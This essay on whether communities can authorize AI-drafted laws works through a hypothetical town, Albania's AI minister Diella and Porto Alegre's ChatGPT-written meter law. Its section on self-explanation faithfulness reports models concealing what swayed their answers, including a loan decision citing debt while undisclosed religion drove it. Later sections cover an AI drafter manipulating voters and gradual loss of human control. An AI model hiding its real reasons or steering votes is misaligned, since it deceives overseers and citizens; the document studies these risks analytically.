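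How much voters must understand depends on whether authorization requires them to understand a law or only to be able to. Slater mentions both possibilities when he discusses liability. Human laws usually meet the weaker requirement. A resident who has never read the water ordinance can read it, ask a councillor what clause 9 is for, or find a journalist who knows. When a black-box AI makes the decision, there is nobody to ask for the reasons. Lazar similarly answers the objection that human minds are opaque too by arguing that a court or agency can show what evidence it considered and which rules it followed, whatever the judge was thinking.

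If authorization requires actual understanding, many existing laws fall short, as Lovett would probably accept. But this weakness in human lawmaking doesn't justify making it worse. A town where only 300 of 10,000 voters understand an ordinance is much better off than one where nobody does, because the 300 can warn the rest. Opposition parties also have a motive to find and publicize a bill's faults, which they can do only if someone understands it. A voter who knows only that her party opposes the bill has therefore learned something about it.

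Voter ignorance shows that authorization is already weak, but it does not justify a lower standard for AI. Anyone who rejects an ordinance drafted by an AI because most residents would not study it has to reject most referendums for the same reason. An AI might strengthen authorization, since it could answer residents' questions in plain language at any hour, but how much it would help depends on whether its answers are true.

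### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers call a model's explanation of its own decision faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes rewarding a model in training for mentioning a factor if and only if that factor changed its answer. Without the "only if" condition, a model could appear honest by listing every factor it could generate.

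The usual test asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors answer B. If the model switches to B, researchers check whether its working mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 downloadable reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Young used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the working acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. Young cites earlier results of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

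By a keyword count, the models' working acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but their answers did so in only about 28.6%. This second result matters more to voters because residents who asked Millford's AI about its draft would normally see only the answer. Publishing the working as well would give the accountant much more information.

Even the best model would often fail to disclose everything that influenced a draft. If five factors shaped the draft and the model disclosed each independently at its rate of 89.9%, it would disclose all five only 59% of the time.

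Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for undisclosed influences on AI models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Their program made pairs of applications that differed in one respect and compared seven models' decisions on them. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, calling its ratio of debt to income a decisive problem, and approved the other, calling the same ratio acceptable. It mentioned religion in neither case. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the added sentence changed its decision, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

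This evidence is limited because it comes from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from legislation, and because the measurements depend on who or what judges the explanations. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), however, doubts that these explanations come from genuine introspection, and notes that asking a model to explain itself can change what it decides.

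Faithfulness may also be improving. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could change an input so that their own decision would reverse. Larger models succeeded much more reliably, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. These explanations are especially useful because people can check them. If, according to its explanation, Millford's AI would have proposed a 40% discount had the reservoir cost $2 million more, the council can change that figure and run the AI again.

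The council could also use Arcuschin and colleagues' method by giving the AI two briefs that are identical except that one names a company hoping to sell the town water meters. If only the draft based on that brief requires new meters, and the AI's explanation mentions just the leaks, the council has found an influence that the AI did not disclose. The voters could still adopt the meter clause if the case for it were good enough, but they would know to look for other evidence about the leaks.

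### How far an AI can move voters

Voters can also misunderstand a law because someone set out to persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which people in the United Kingdom discussed a political issue with an AI instructed to change their minds. Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained.

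The most persuasive arguments were full of information, but LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that they also tended to be the least accurate. A resident who had heard twenty claims about the water tariff, six of them false, might feel better informed than before but understand the tariff less well.

AI persuasion seems to have larger effects on ballot measures than on well-known candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes a study around the 2024 American presidential election in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Scientific American, the conversations moved people by a couple of percentage points, and the largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. PsyPost's *AI can change political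 opinions* reports that support among skeptics of that measure rose by nearly 15 points. Support among its proponents also fell considerably when the AI argued against it.

The AI's ability to push people either way matters for attributability. If a town voted yes but would have voted no if the AI had been given the opposite instruction, the result seems to depend heavily on whoever gave the instruction. Human campaigns also try to push voters both ways, but usually at the same time, and voters hear both sides.

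Participants in the election study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might differ in real politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, suggests that they can be much smaller. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month by about one point, which was indistinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation about the policy shifted it by 21 points. A secret slant in an everyday assistant may therefore be less dangerous to a referendum than an official chatbot that residents consult about the ballot, although some of the 21-point shift would probably fade before election day.

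AI may be able to change what people do without changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the proportion of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. The AI versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behavior most. People who learned more changed their attitudes more, but learning had no such link with signing. Voting is also an action, so an AI might be able to raise the yes vote without improving anyone's understanding of the law.

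### When the drafter also explains the draft

Convenience favors using one system for both jobs, since the AI that wrote the ordinance is available to answer questions about it. This gives the drafter a second kind of influence over the vote. In the agenda-setter example, with a median voter who wanted a 50% discount and a fallback of 20%, any draft below 80% could pass. More generally, if the median voter wants *m* and the fallback is *q*, with *q* below *m*, a draft can pass up to a limit of

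2*m* − *q*.

If the AI's explanations persuade the median voter to want a 55% discount instead of 50%, the limit rises from 80% to 90%, two points for every point of persuasion. The AI can also raise the limit to 90% by misleading voters into believing that rejecting the draft would cut the discount to 10%. A persuasive effect that looks small in an experiment could therefore matter a great deal when the system doing the persuading also chooses the proposal.

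A council's approval rate would not show whether it had examined the AI's drafts. Suppose the AI sends the council 100 drafts, five of which contain serious errors. A council that reads nothing approves all 100, and a careful council that catches four of the errors still approves 96. A better test is to plant a few errors and see how many the council finds. Officials are more likely to defer to an AI when their organization introduces it to save money and leaves each of them with more cases to check. They do not always defer, however. At the Swedish Public Employment Service, staff seem to have overridden a profiling tool more often than its designers intended.

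Slater's human explainers do not solve this problem if everything they know about the ordinance comes from the drafter. The accountant who repeats the AI's summary lends it her credibility without independently checking it. To check it, she would have to read the ordinance herself and work out what a tenant, a pensioner and a family of five would pay.

Millford could have someone other than the drafter explain the ordinance. It could give supporters and opponents equal space in the voters' guide, and let each side use an AI from a different company to search for faults in the other's case. The town's auditor could calculate typical bills under the draft and under the fallback without using the AI, and the ballot paper could show them in a short table. A week before the vote, the town could ask a random sample of residents what would happen to their own bills if the ordinance passed. If most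 of them got it wrong, the council would have good reason to postpone the vote.

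## How often and how specifically a community must decide, and whether it may hand over power for good

Preparing voters this carefully takes time, so a community cannot do it for every decision. Slater describes two extremes. Citizens could authorize every aspect of every policy, which he thinks only a direct democracy with compulsory voting could achieve. Or they could let Landru, his imagined AI lawmaker, decide everything, with a vote every fifty years on whether to keep it.

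Voting on every decision and voting very rarely both cause problems. As a rough example, suppose a country makes 200 important decisions a year. A citizen who studied each one for three hours would spend 600 hours a year, about a third of a full-time job. If the country voted only once every fifty years, a single yes or no would cover 10,000 decisions, and nobody could tell from the result what citizens thought of any one of them. If Landru were equally likely to make a serious mistake at any time between votes, voters would wait 25 years on average for a chance to respond.

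Slater wants authorization to be regular because he treats autonomy as a property of a whole life or history, but he does not say how often these "approval elections" should be held. Holding the same vote more often would not help much. An annual vote on Landru would cover 200 decisions instead of 10,000, but a citizen who liked its health policy and hated its taxes would still have to accept or reject both. Rejecting Landru would also leave the country without a lawmaker until it had rebuilt a parliament, so most people might vote yes every year almost regardless of what Landru did. Regular votes are more useful when voters can reject part of an arrangement and have a workable alternative.

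A fixed schedule is also a poor guide to when a new vote is due. Stone and Mittelstadt hold that a power relation must be legitimated again whenever the parties or the power itself changes. On this principle, Millford should vote again if it buys its AI from a different company or starts letting the AI disconnect households that don't pay, even if the last vote was a month ago. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that would trigger a new decision automatically. An organization can commit in advance to holding a binding public process whenever it is about to deploy a new model, and it can grant a power for only two years or until a model passes a particular test. The rules are meant for AI companies that hand decisions to the public, the reverse of Landru, but a town could write the same conditions into an ordinance.

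### Granting a power and setting its limits

Stone and Mittelstadt propose a middle way between Slater's extremes, in answer to the objection that neither the public nor its representatives know enough to make technical decisions. They point out that legislatures grant companies the power to sell insurance, decide how much capital an insurer must hold and forbid discrimination, but let insurers set premiums within those rules. Legislatures could authorize automated systems in the same way, leaving experts to work out how best to comply.

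The comparison with insurance makes Millford's situation look slightly better than it is, because a driver who dislikes a premium can often try another company, while a Millford household has only one set of pipes. The limits also have to stay in place. Schneier and Sanders report that private insurers use algorithms to approve and refuse treatment under Medicare Advantage, a public program that covers about thirty million Americans, and that these decisions can override a doctor's recommendation. In 2025 the Trump administration removed these insurers' duty to avoid AI-enabled discrimination against patients. If a legislature grants a power on certain conditions and the executive then removes those conditions, the legislature's vote no longer authorizes what the system does.

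Millford's third arrangement, in which the AI sets charges within limits that the council enacts, is an example of what Stone and Mittelstadt propose. Whether it leaves the real choice with the council depends on the limits. Suppose that the waterworks has to raise an average of $300 a year from each household. Half the households live in flats and use 60 cubic meters of water, and the other half live in houses with gardens and use 240. The council lets the AI pick any price between $1 and $2 per cubic meter, and a fixed fee makes up the rest. Leaving the discount aside, the bills are:

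| Price per cubic meter | Fixed fee | A flat pays | A house pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $150 | $210 | $390 |
| $1.60 | $60 | $156 | $444 |
| $2.00 | $0 | $120 | $480 |

Even a range that sounds narrow, such as $1 to $2, can leave the main dispute to the AI. If the homeowners' candidates campaigned for $1 and the tenants' candidates for $2, both programs fit inside the range, and the council has decided only that the AI should choose between them. If the council also caps the fixed fee at $60, the price cannot fall below $1.60, and a flat pays between $120 and $156. The council has then settled the main dispute in the tenants' favor and can answer for that decision, while the AI still has plenty to work out, such as how demand will respond to the price.

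Limits are too loose when they leave open the questions that divide the community. Even a resident who doesn't understand the AI can check this by listing what the candidates argued about and seeing whether the ordinance settles each dispute. But this test misses issues that nobody foresaw. In a drought, watering gardens might become the biggest issue in town, and the ordinance might not cover it. The council would need to have provided for such cases, for instance by requiring the AI to refer the matter back if the reservoir fell below a certain level.

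### Where the law draws the line

John Locke argues in section 141 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a legislature may not transfer its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people gave it authority "only to make laws, and not to make legislators". A council that let an AI set all of Millford's charges without limits would be making a legislator. Locke's rule binds the legislature, but he thought the people themselves could decide who makes their laws. The rule would have forbidden Landru's politicians to abdicate on their own authority, but it doesn't clearly rule out the referendum.

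American courts are much more permissive. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has let Congress give others the power to fill in a law as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" for them to follow. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, calls this test "remarkably lax" and notes that the Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much power only twice, both times in 1935.

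The case that prompted the comment, the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), closely resembles Millford's. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to collect money from telephone companies to help pay for service in poor and remote areas, and let the commission decide how much. The commission resets the rate every quarter, using figures from a private company. According to SCOTUSblog, a lower court had objected to both the lack of an intelligible principle and the outsourcing.

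The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the statute lets the commission raise only what is "sufficient" for the program, which sets a floor as well as a ceiling. The challengers wanted a numerical limit, but Kagan answered that a numerical cap of $5 trillion would hardly limit anything, according to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Delays Delegation’s Reckoning for Another Day*. Millford's price range has the same fault on a smaller scale, and a stated purpose may constrain an AI better than a wide range does. The Court also requires Congress to give more specific guidance when it grants broader power, according to The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change*.

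According to Supreme Court Case Tracker's summary, the private company's role was acceptable partly because the commission kept ultimate authority over it. Yet under the commission's own rules, the proposed rate takes effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. Because the rate needs no active approval, this is delegation with a veto. A court that accepted this arrangement might well accept an AI in the company's place. Broad delegation still has opponents, however, and *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* argues that none of the Court's precedents prevents it from striking down a law of this kind in future.

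The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr had already applied these doctrines to machine learning in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), and saw little cause for concern. They argued that a learning algorithm needs a mathematical goal, so an agency that uses one has to state its aim more precisely than the intelligible-principle test has ever required. They also argued that algorithms lack the self-interest that makes courts wary of delegation to private companies.

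This was a good argument about the systems of 2017, but it leaves out the person who turns the statute into mathematics. If the council asks for charges that are "fair and affordable" and an engineer tells the system to minimize unpaid bills, the system might charge pensioners more because they always pay. That goal is precise, but the council never chose it. The argument also fits language models less well, since people instruct them in ordinary words and their training may have given them tendencies that nobody specified.

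Germany's rules are stricter, partly because the Reichstag voted by 444 to 94 in March 1933 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws. Article 80 of the postwar constitution requires any statute that delegates the power to issue regulations to specify the content, purpose and scope of that power. It lists the federal government, a federal minister and the state governments as possible recipients, but not an AI. The Federal Constitutional Court has also held that parliament must decide essential matters itself, especially those that affect basic rights. In 1978 it ruled that whether to permit nuclear power was one of them. "Essential" is about as vague as Slater's "important", but a court can make it more definite case by case.

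A separate German rule covers decisions about individuals. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority fully automate such a decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment. Under a rule like this, an AI could apply Millford's tariff to each meter reading, but a person would have to decide whether to forgive a widower's debt. This makes good sense as a rule about authorization, because where a decision leaves no discretion, the legislature has already made the choice and the machine only carries it out. The rule does not reserve all important decisions for people, though, since a mechanical calculation can produce a ruinous bill.

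### Letting AIs govern AI

Administrative law may also help with delegation to AI. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that expert agencies know more than the legislatures that create them and sometimes drift from their purpose. Legislatures and courts have still found ways to control them. They limit what an agency may do, make it consult the public and require it to give its true reasons, even where judges could not tell whether its decision was the best one.

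Caputo suggests treating AIs in a similar way. An AI could work out how capable a new model must be before its developer has to test it thoroughly for dangers, as long as the AI had clear guidance and an accountable person could still accept or reject the result. It could also decide how to divide a company's safety testers among risks, with people approving only large changes. Some matters might stay with humans, or with AIs under close human direction. Caputo's examples are the thresholds for critical risks and the military use of autonomous AI.

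The comparison with agencies is helpful, but Caputo acknowledges that it is incomplete. Agency officials give reasons to courts that can make them start again and to a Congress that can cut their budget. Caputo hopes that people will eventually see more clearly why an AI acted than why an agency did. For now, models' explanations leave out many of the influences on their answers, so a court that asked an AI why it acted could not be confident of getting the real reasons.

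*Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI agents will shape the law, including the rules that govern them. An AI that recommends how often people should inspect AIs is influencing its own supervision, a problem that agencies also raise in a milder form. Ovadya and colleagues use the word "metagovernance" for decisions about when and how a decision process is used. Millford could let its AI set prices, draft ordinances and schedule repairs and still be in charge, as long as people decided when to review those powers. If the AI also decided when to review them, the town would have lost control of everything else it had delegated.

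### Whether a people may vote itself out of power

A community could vote to hand over even its power of review, but Jean-Jacques Rousseau denied that such a vote could succeed. In *The Social Contract* he argued that a people can transfer its power but not its will. It can say that it now wants what a certain man wants, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow, because it is "absurd for the will to bind itself for the future". He added that a people that simply promises to obey ceases, by that promise, to be a people.

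People bind their future wills when they marry or take out a mortgage. But a borrower knows the terms and still decides everything else, while citizens who promise to obey Landru for ever do not know what they are promising to do. Rousseau's point about dissolution is stronger, because if nobody is left who can act as the people, Landru's later laws cannot be made the people's own.

Rousseau also wanted the people to meet at fixed times without being summoned, and more often the stronger the government was. Each meeting would open with two votes, one on whether to keep the present form of government and one on whether to leave it in the hands of those now running it. These votes are very like Slater's approval elections, except that Rousseau had the people make the laws as well and delegated only their execution. Separating the two questions would be sensible for an AI too, because citizens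 might want to keep machine drafting but change the machine.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should generally be able to make whatever agreements they like, but that no court should enforce a contract in which an individual sells himself into slavery. Mill reasoned that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, which this choice would end, so freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free". Robert Nozick, by contrast, thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery.

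Mill's argument undermines only the permanence of a delegation. If Millford voted to let an AI set its water charges for ever, a later council could treat the delegation as valid and the words "for ever" as void. The case against irrevocable delegation is also stronger for a town than for a person who sells himself into slavery, because the majority gives away the freedom of residents who voted no and of children who could not vote. Someone could therefore agree with Nozick that a person may sell himself into slavery and still object to a town's irrevocable delegation.

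In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs to the living. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half the adults alive at a given time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires then. People live longer now. If adult life runs from 18 to 78 and ages are evenly spread, then 30 years after an arrangement begins, half of all adults will have had no vote on it. Just before Slater's fifty-year vote, five in six adults would be living under a decision they had no part in.

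Jefferson also answered the objection that later generations can repeal any law they dislike. He argued that repeal requires somebody to assemble a majority and overcome factions, bribery and procedural obstacles, so a law that expires is easier to control than one that must be repealed. Madison replied that nobody could rely on property or contracts as the expiry date approached, and that debts for lasting improvements may fairly fall on the people who enjoy them. He also thought it reasonable to infer consent when a majority leaves a law alone.

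Millford can take something from each of them. The AI's power to set prices could lapse every four years unless the council renewed it, while the last prices stayed in force until the council set new ones. The AI's supporters would then have to win a vote to renew its power, but they could not frighten the council by warning that the town would have no water charges.

An important reply to all three philosophers is that constitutions also bind people who never voted for them. Amending the American Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so the legislatures of thirteen states that together have under 5% of the population can in principle block a change. If past generations may bind the living in this way, the objection to Landru might seem selective.

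But much of what a constitution entrenches, such as regular elections and free speech, helps later generations govern themselves. Germany's constitution goes further, since Article 79 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. It binds later voters, but only to stop them from doing what Landru's citizens did. A constitution also contains a limited number of rules that anyone can read before voting on it, and leaves the rest of the law to be made later, whereas Landru's citizens bound their children to laws nobody had yet written. Where a constitution entrenches ordinary policy, the reply loses its force, because Lovett and Zuehl already count rigid constitutions among the things that reduce self-government.

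### The right to take power back and the ability to do it

Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 was due to expire after four years, but the Reichstag voted to renew it in 1937, when only one party was legal. A scheduled vote protects a community only if whoever holds the power cannot control the voters or their representatives.

A community can lose the ability to take power back even if no dictator seizes it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their civilization even if no AI ever rebelled. According to the summary in *Human empowerment in an AI society*, as people handed over power little by little, the economy, the state and culture would rely less on them and drift away from their interests. Governments have had to take some account of citizens because they need citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did that work,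 citizens could keep all their current legal rights but lose much of what makes governments respect those rights.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, developed the point about the state in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025. In his account, which does not depend on AI disobeying people, citizens become a liability to their country once AI can do everything they do at lower cost. Their only remaining way to exert influence is activism for a larger share of what AI produces. Democracies that kept respecting their citizens' rights might then be at a disadvantage against governments that restricted those rights.

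The argument is plausible but hard to test, because no state has yet been able to do without both its citizens' money and their work. Norway's government has drawn a large income from oil for decades without becoming less democratic, which suggests that a state can do without much of its citizens' money and still answer to them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still needs people to run its hospitals and army.

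Suppose that after ten years nobody on Millford's staff can set water charges, only the AI's supplier can read the usage data, and rebuilding what the town once had would cost $400,000. The council may still take the power back at any meeting, but leaving would save money only if the supplier's terms had become worse by more than $400,000 in total, or $100 for each of the town's 4,000 households. The right to revoke therefore doesn't protect residents against smaller losses.

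The town could keep that cost down by insisting on owning its data in a usable form and having its staff set the charges without the AI for one quarter of every year. Keeping two people who could do this might cost each household $50 a year. After ten years without trouble, many residents would probably call it a waste, and each council would be tempted to leave the expense to the next one.

A community's practical ability to remove an AI matters to authorization as well as to safety. Rousseau treated the people's silence as consent to their rulers' commands, but only while the people were free to oppose them. Similarly, Millford can be said to renew its arrangement each year if it keeps its AI because it prefers it, but not if it keeps the AI because it no longer has an alternative.

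### Albania's AI minister

Albania appears to have gone further than any other country in giving an AI a formal place in government. Diella began as a chatbot in January 2025. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet member that would oversee all public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Schmidt and Sorota, in *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, took the announcement to mean that Diella would award all government contracts, worth over $1 billion a year. They called it the first real step toward government by algorithm and objected that algorithms cannot choose between competing values.

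Albania's constitution lets only people who could stand for parliament become ministers, so Diella, which is software, cannot legally be one despite its title. Tirana Times reports that the third article of the president's decree appointing Rama as prime minister also made him directly responsible for Diella. Like the British rule that makes an officer responsible for a computer's operation, the decree leaves unclear how far Rama must answer for each thing the system does.

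Diella's powers have also lagged behind those announced. In August 2026, eleven months after its promotion, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported only that Rama expected it to help "eventually" with monitoring purchases and evaluating tenders. Helping to evaluate tenders is an advisory role. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that Rama called Diella an AI "instrument" at the United Nations that September.

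The government still publicly treats Diella as a minister. On November 17, 2026, Diella presented a new system of centralized procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026) reports Rama saying that everything will now pass through Diella. A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, is due to join it soon, according to Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026).

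"Everything passes through Diella" could describe a filing system or a decision-maker. As in Millford, the test is what happens if the officials do nothing. If a contract still needs an official's decision, Diella is at most a powerful adviser. If Diella's choice of supplier takes effect unless someone intervenes, Albania has delegated the decision, and parliament ought to have fixed the criteria for choosing, such as how to weigh a low price against a local firm's jobs. Honest people disagree about such criteria, so a promise of clean tenders does not settle them.

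Albania could probably withdraw Diella's title easily now. That may change once every ministry buys through the system, and much will depend on who maintains it. The National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella, is under investigation. In December 2025 two of its senior officials were under house arrest in a case about rigged tenders, according to Tirana Times. Prosecutors also accuse officials there of favoring a criminal group and taking kickbacks, IntelliNews reports. The accusations are about people, not the software, but whoever can alter the system could decide who wins a contract while the public believed an incorruptible machine had chosen. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. The decree puts Rama in charge, but Albanians can hold him responsible for Diella's decisions only if they can find out which ones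 it made.

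## AI in real lawmaking: who drafted, who voted and what was disclosed

When an elected legislature votes on an AI's draft, it is much clearer who made the decision than it is with Diella. But it still matters what the AI wrote, whether the members knew an AI had written it, whether they could change the text, and who answers for the law afterwards. The best-documented case concerns a water department, like Millford's, in a city where thieves steal water meters.

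### The stolen-meter law in Porto Alegre

Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, has 1.3 million people and a 36-member council. In June 2023, councillor Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT to write a bill that would stop the water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. His request was 49 words long (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023, *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*), and ChatGPT answered in about 15 seconds (Scottish Legal News, *Brazil*).

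A file from the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, the city council, shows ChatGPT's eight articles beside the version the council's staff prepared. Rosário's office submitted the AI's text unchanged on June 7. ChatGPT had reached its length limit, so the statement of reasons broke off mid-sentence. Rosário did not notice until the council's drafting section told him. His office then sent a second statement of reasons, also written by ChatGPT, and two days later the drafting section returned a revised bill.

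| | Rosário's request | ChatGPT's draft | The law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is spared the cost of a new meter | The property owner | The property owner | The user of the service |
| Deadline for replacing the meter | None | 30 days | 30 days |
| If the department misses the deadline | Nothing | No water bill for the time without a meter | No charge for the time without a meter |
| Customers who failed to protect the meter | Nothing | May have to pay | May have to pay |
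| Power to add further rules | Nothing | The water department has it | Removed |

ChatGPT wrote the entire bill that Rosário submitted, but the staff changed it before the mayor signed it as Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023). They turned the free-standing bill into an amendment to a 1987 law, cut one article and replaced "owner" with "user", which would matter to a tenant who pays the water bill. News reports that described the law as written entirely by AI were therefore not quite right about the signed version.

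ChatGPT's draft still included several policy choices that Rosário had not asked for. According to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), he told a Brazilian news site that he liked the idea of waiving the bills and kept it "even though it wasn't mine". The waiver seems to make a lot depend on a single day, since a customer whose new meter arrives on day 30 can still owe for a month of water, while one whose meter arrives a day later owes nothing for the whole period. A smaller penalty that grew with the delay would also have been reasonable.

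The council's chief lawyer and its constitution and justice committee both examined the bill before the vote, but considered only whether it was lawful. In July the lawyer found that it was and left its merits to the councillors (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23*, 2023). ChatGPT had argued that charging customers could be unfair because the water department was responsible for protecting public property. The lawyer cited court rulings that normally make the customer responsible for looking after the meter, but thought a law could shift that duty to the city. In August the committee cleared the bill by seven votes to none, with Rosário among the seven (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, *Parecer CCJ*, 2023).

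The full council passed the bill unanimously in October, and the mayor signed it on November 23. Six days later, Rosário revealed on social media that AI had written it.

### Whether the councillors authorized it

Rosário had deliberately kept the AI's role secret. He told Jeantet and Savarese that if he had disclosed it, the bill "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote", and that residents should not risk losing the bill just because an AI had written it. He also wanted to start a debate. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, first called the episode a "dangerous precedent", but changed his mind within days after reading more about the subject.

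There is a good case that the councillors authorized the law. They had the full one-page text, which anyone who pays a water bill can follow, and a lawyer's opinion on it. They could propose amendments, and the existing rules would have stayed in force if they had voted no. Nothing about the law's effects was hidden from them. On one theory, legislators need only intend to enact the text before them, and the councillors plainly did. On a more demanding view, somebody must have had a reason for the words, and Rosário had a reason for keeping the waiver. He observed that councillors often copy laws from other cities, and nobody suggests that those laws lack authority because their sponsors did not write them.

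The case against begins with Rosário's own prediction. If he was right, the councillors agreed only because they did not know something they would have thought important. People ordinarily doubt consent obtained this way.

But whether hiding a fact undermines consent depends on what the fact is about. Someone who buys a house from a seller who hid the flooding in the cellar has not agreed to buy a house that floods. If the seller hid only the builder's name, the buyer still got the house they inspected. ChatGPT's part in the law looks more like the builder's name, though a buyer might use that name to decide which walls to check. Councillors who see a colleague's bill probably assume that the colleague has thought about why the deadline is 30 days and what the waiver will cost. Here the sponsor had not noticed that the statement of reasons stopped in mid-sentence. If the others had known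 about ChatGPT's part, they might have asked the water department how long it takes to replace a meter.

The vote probably authorized the law, since the councillors understood what they were enacting and could have changed it. Rosário still wronged them by withholding a reason to examine it more closely. The wrong was fairly easy to put right, because once they knew, they could amend or repeal the law. It would have been much more serious if the text had been 900 pages long, because the councillors would have had to rely on the sponsor's care instead of reading it themselves.

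Rosário and the colleagues who voted with him are accountable for the law, and residents can vote them out. No rule required him to disclose anything. Ahead of the 2024 elections, a councillor told the chamber it needed some rules on AI, according to a transcript from the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre.

### Drafts for the US Congress

American legislators have generally been more open about using AI on individual bills. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT in 2023 to help write a bill regulating AI models, and said it produced about 70 percent of what was needed. He favors the practice as long as everyone knows about it, and wants text from ChatGPT to carry a watermark. Schneier and Sanders write that by the end of 2024, a fifth of US state legislative staff reported using AI and another two-fifths were considering it.

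Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026) reports that by August 2026, lawyers in the US House Office of Legislative Counsel, who turn members' proposals into bills, were struggling with large numbers of AI-written drafts, many of them full of errors. Engadget's summary of the report, *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, says the drafts contain wrong terms and incorrect citations. Some of the drafts come from outside groups. One person who has advised the office said that fixing an AI's draft takes longer than writing the bill from scratch.

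Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, gave the example of choosing between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. The choice determines who gets the money. Suppose Congress wants to help households that have spent $1,000 on flood repairs. A $1,000 deduction saves $220 for someone who pays tax at 22 percent, and nothing for someone too poor to owe tax. An ordinary credit saves up to $1,000, but no more than the person owes in tax. A grant gives every household $1,000. If a member asks a chatbot for "tax relief for flood victims" and it writes a deduction, the poorest victims get nothing, and the member may not realize there was a choice.

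Human drafters used to make legislators work out a policy before it was put into legal text. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how this worked under Ward Hussey, the main drafter of American tax law for much of the postwar period. Members first agreed on a policy in plain terms. Hussey then questioned the staff about their aims, the consequences and the alternatives before writing the text. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began to require legislative language before it would consider a proposal, so text could be written before anyone had worked out the policy. The post presents AI drafting as a possible endpoint of this decline, but also suggests that an AI which questioned legislators before drafting might do some of what Hussey did.

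The office's own figures show that it is stretched. *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office prepared 30,494 bills in the two years of the previous Congress, nearly three for every one that members introduced. It has hired many more lawyers since 2019, but 58 percent of its lawyers have served less than ten years. The office received 72 percent more requests in 2025 than in 2023, Gizmodo reports.

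A rough calculation suggests that the increase in requests adds more work than the extra time needed to repair AI drafts. Suppose the office used to get 100 requests and spent ten hours on each, or 1,000 hours in total. If it now gets 172, and half are AI drafts that take twelve hours each while the rest still take ten, the total is 1,892 hours. The additional requests account for 720 of the extra 892 hours, and the slower repairs for the other 172. But nobody has shown how many of the additional requests are due to AI. The complaints about quality come from Politico's interviews with eight current and former officials, several of them anonymous, and not from a count of errors.

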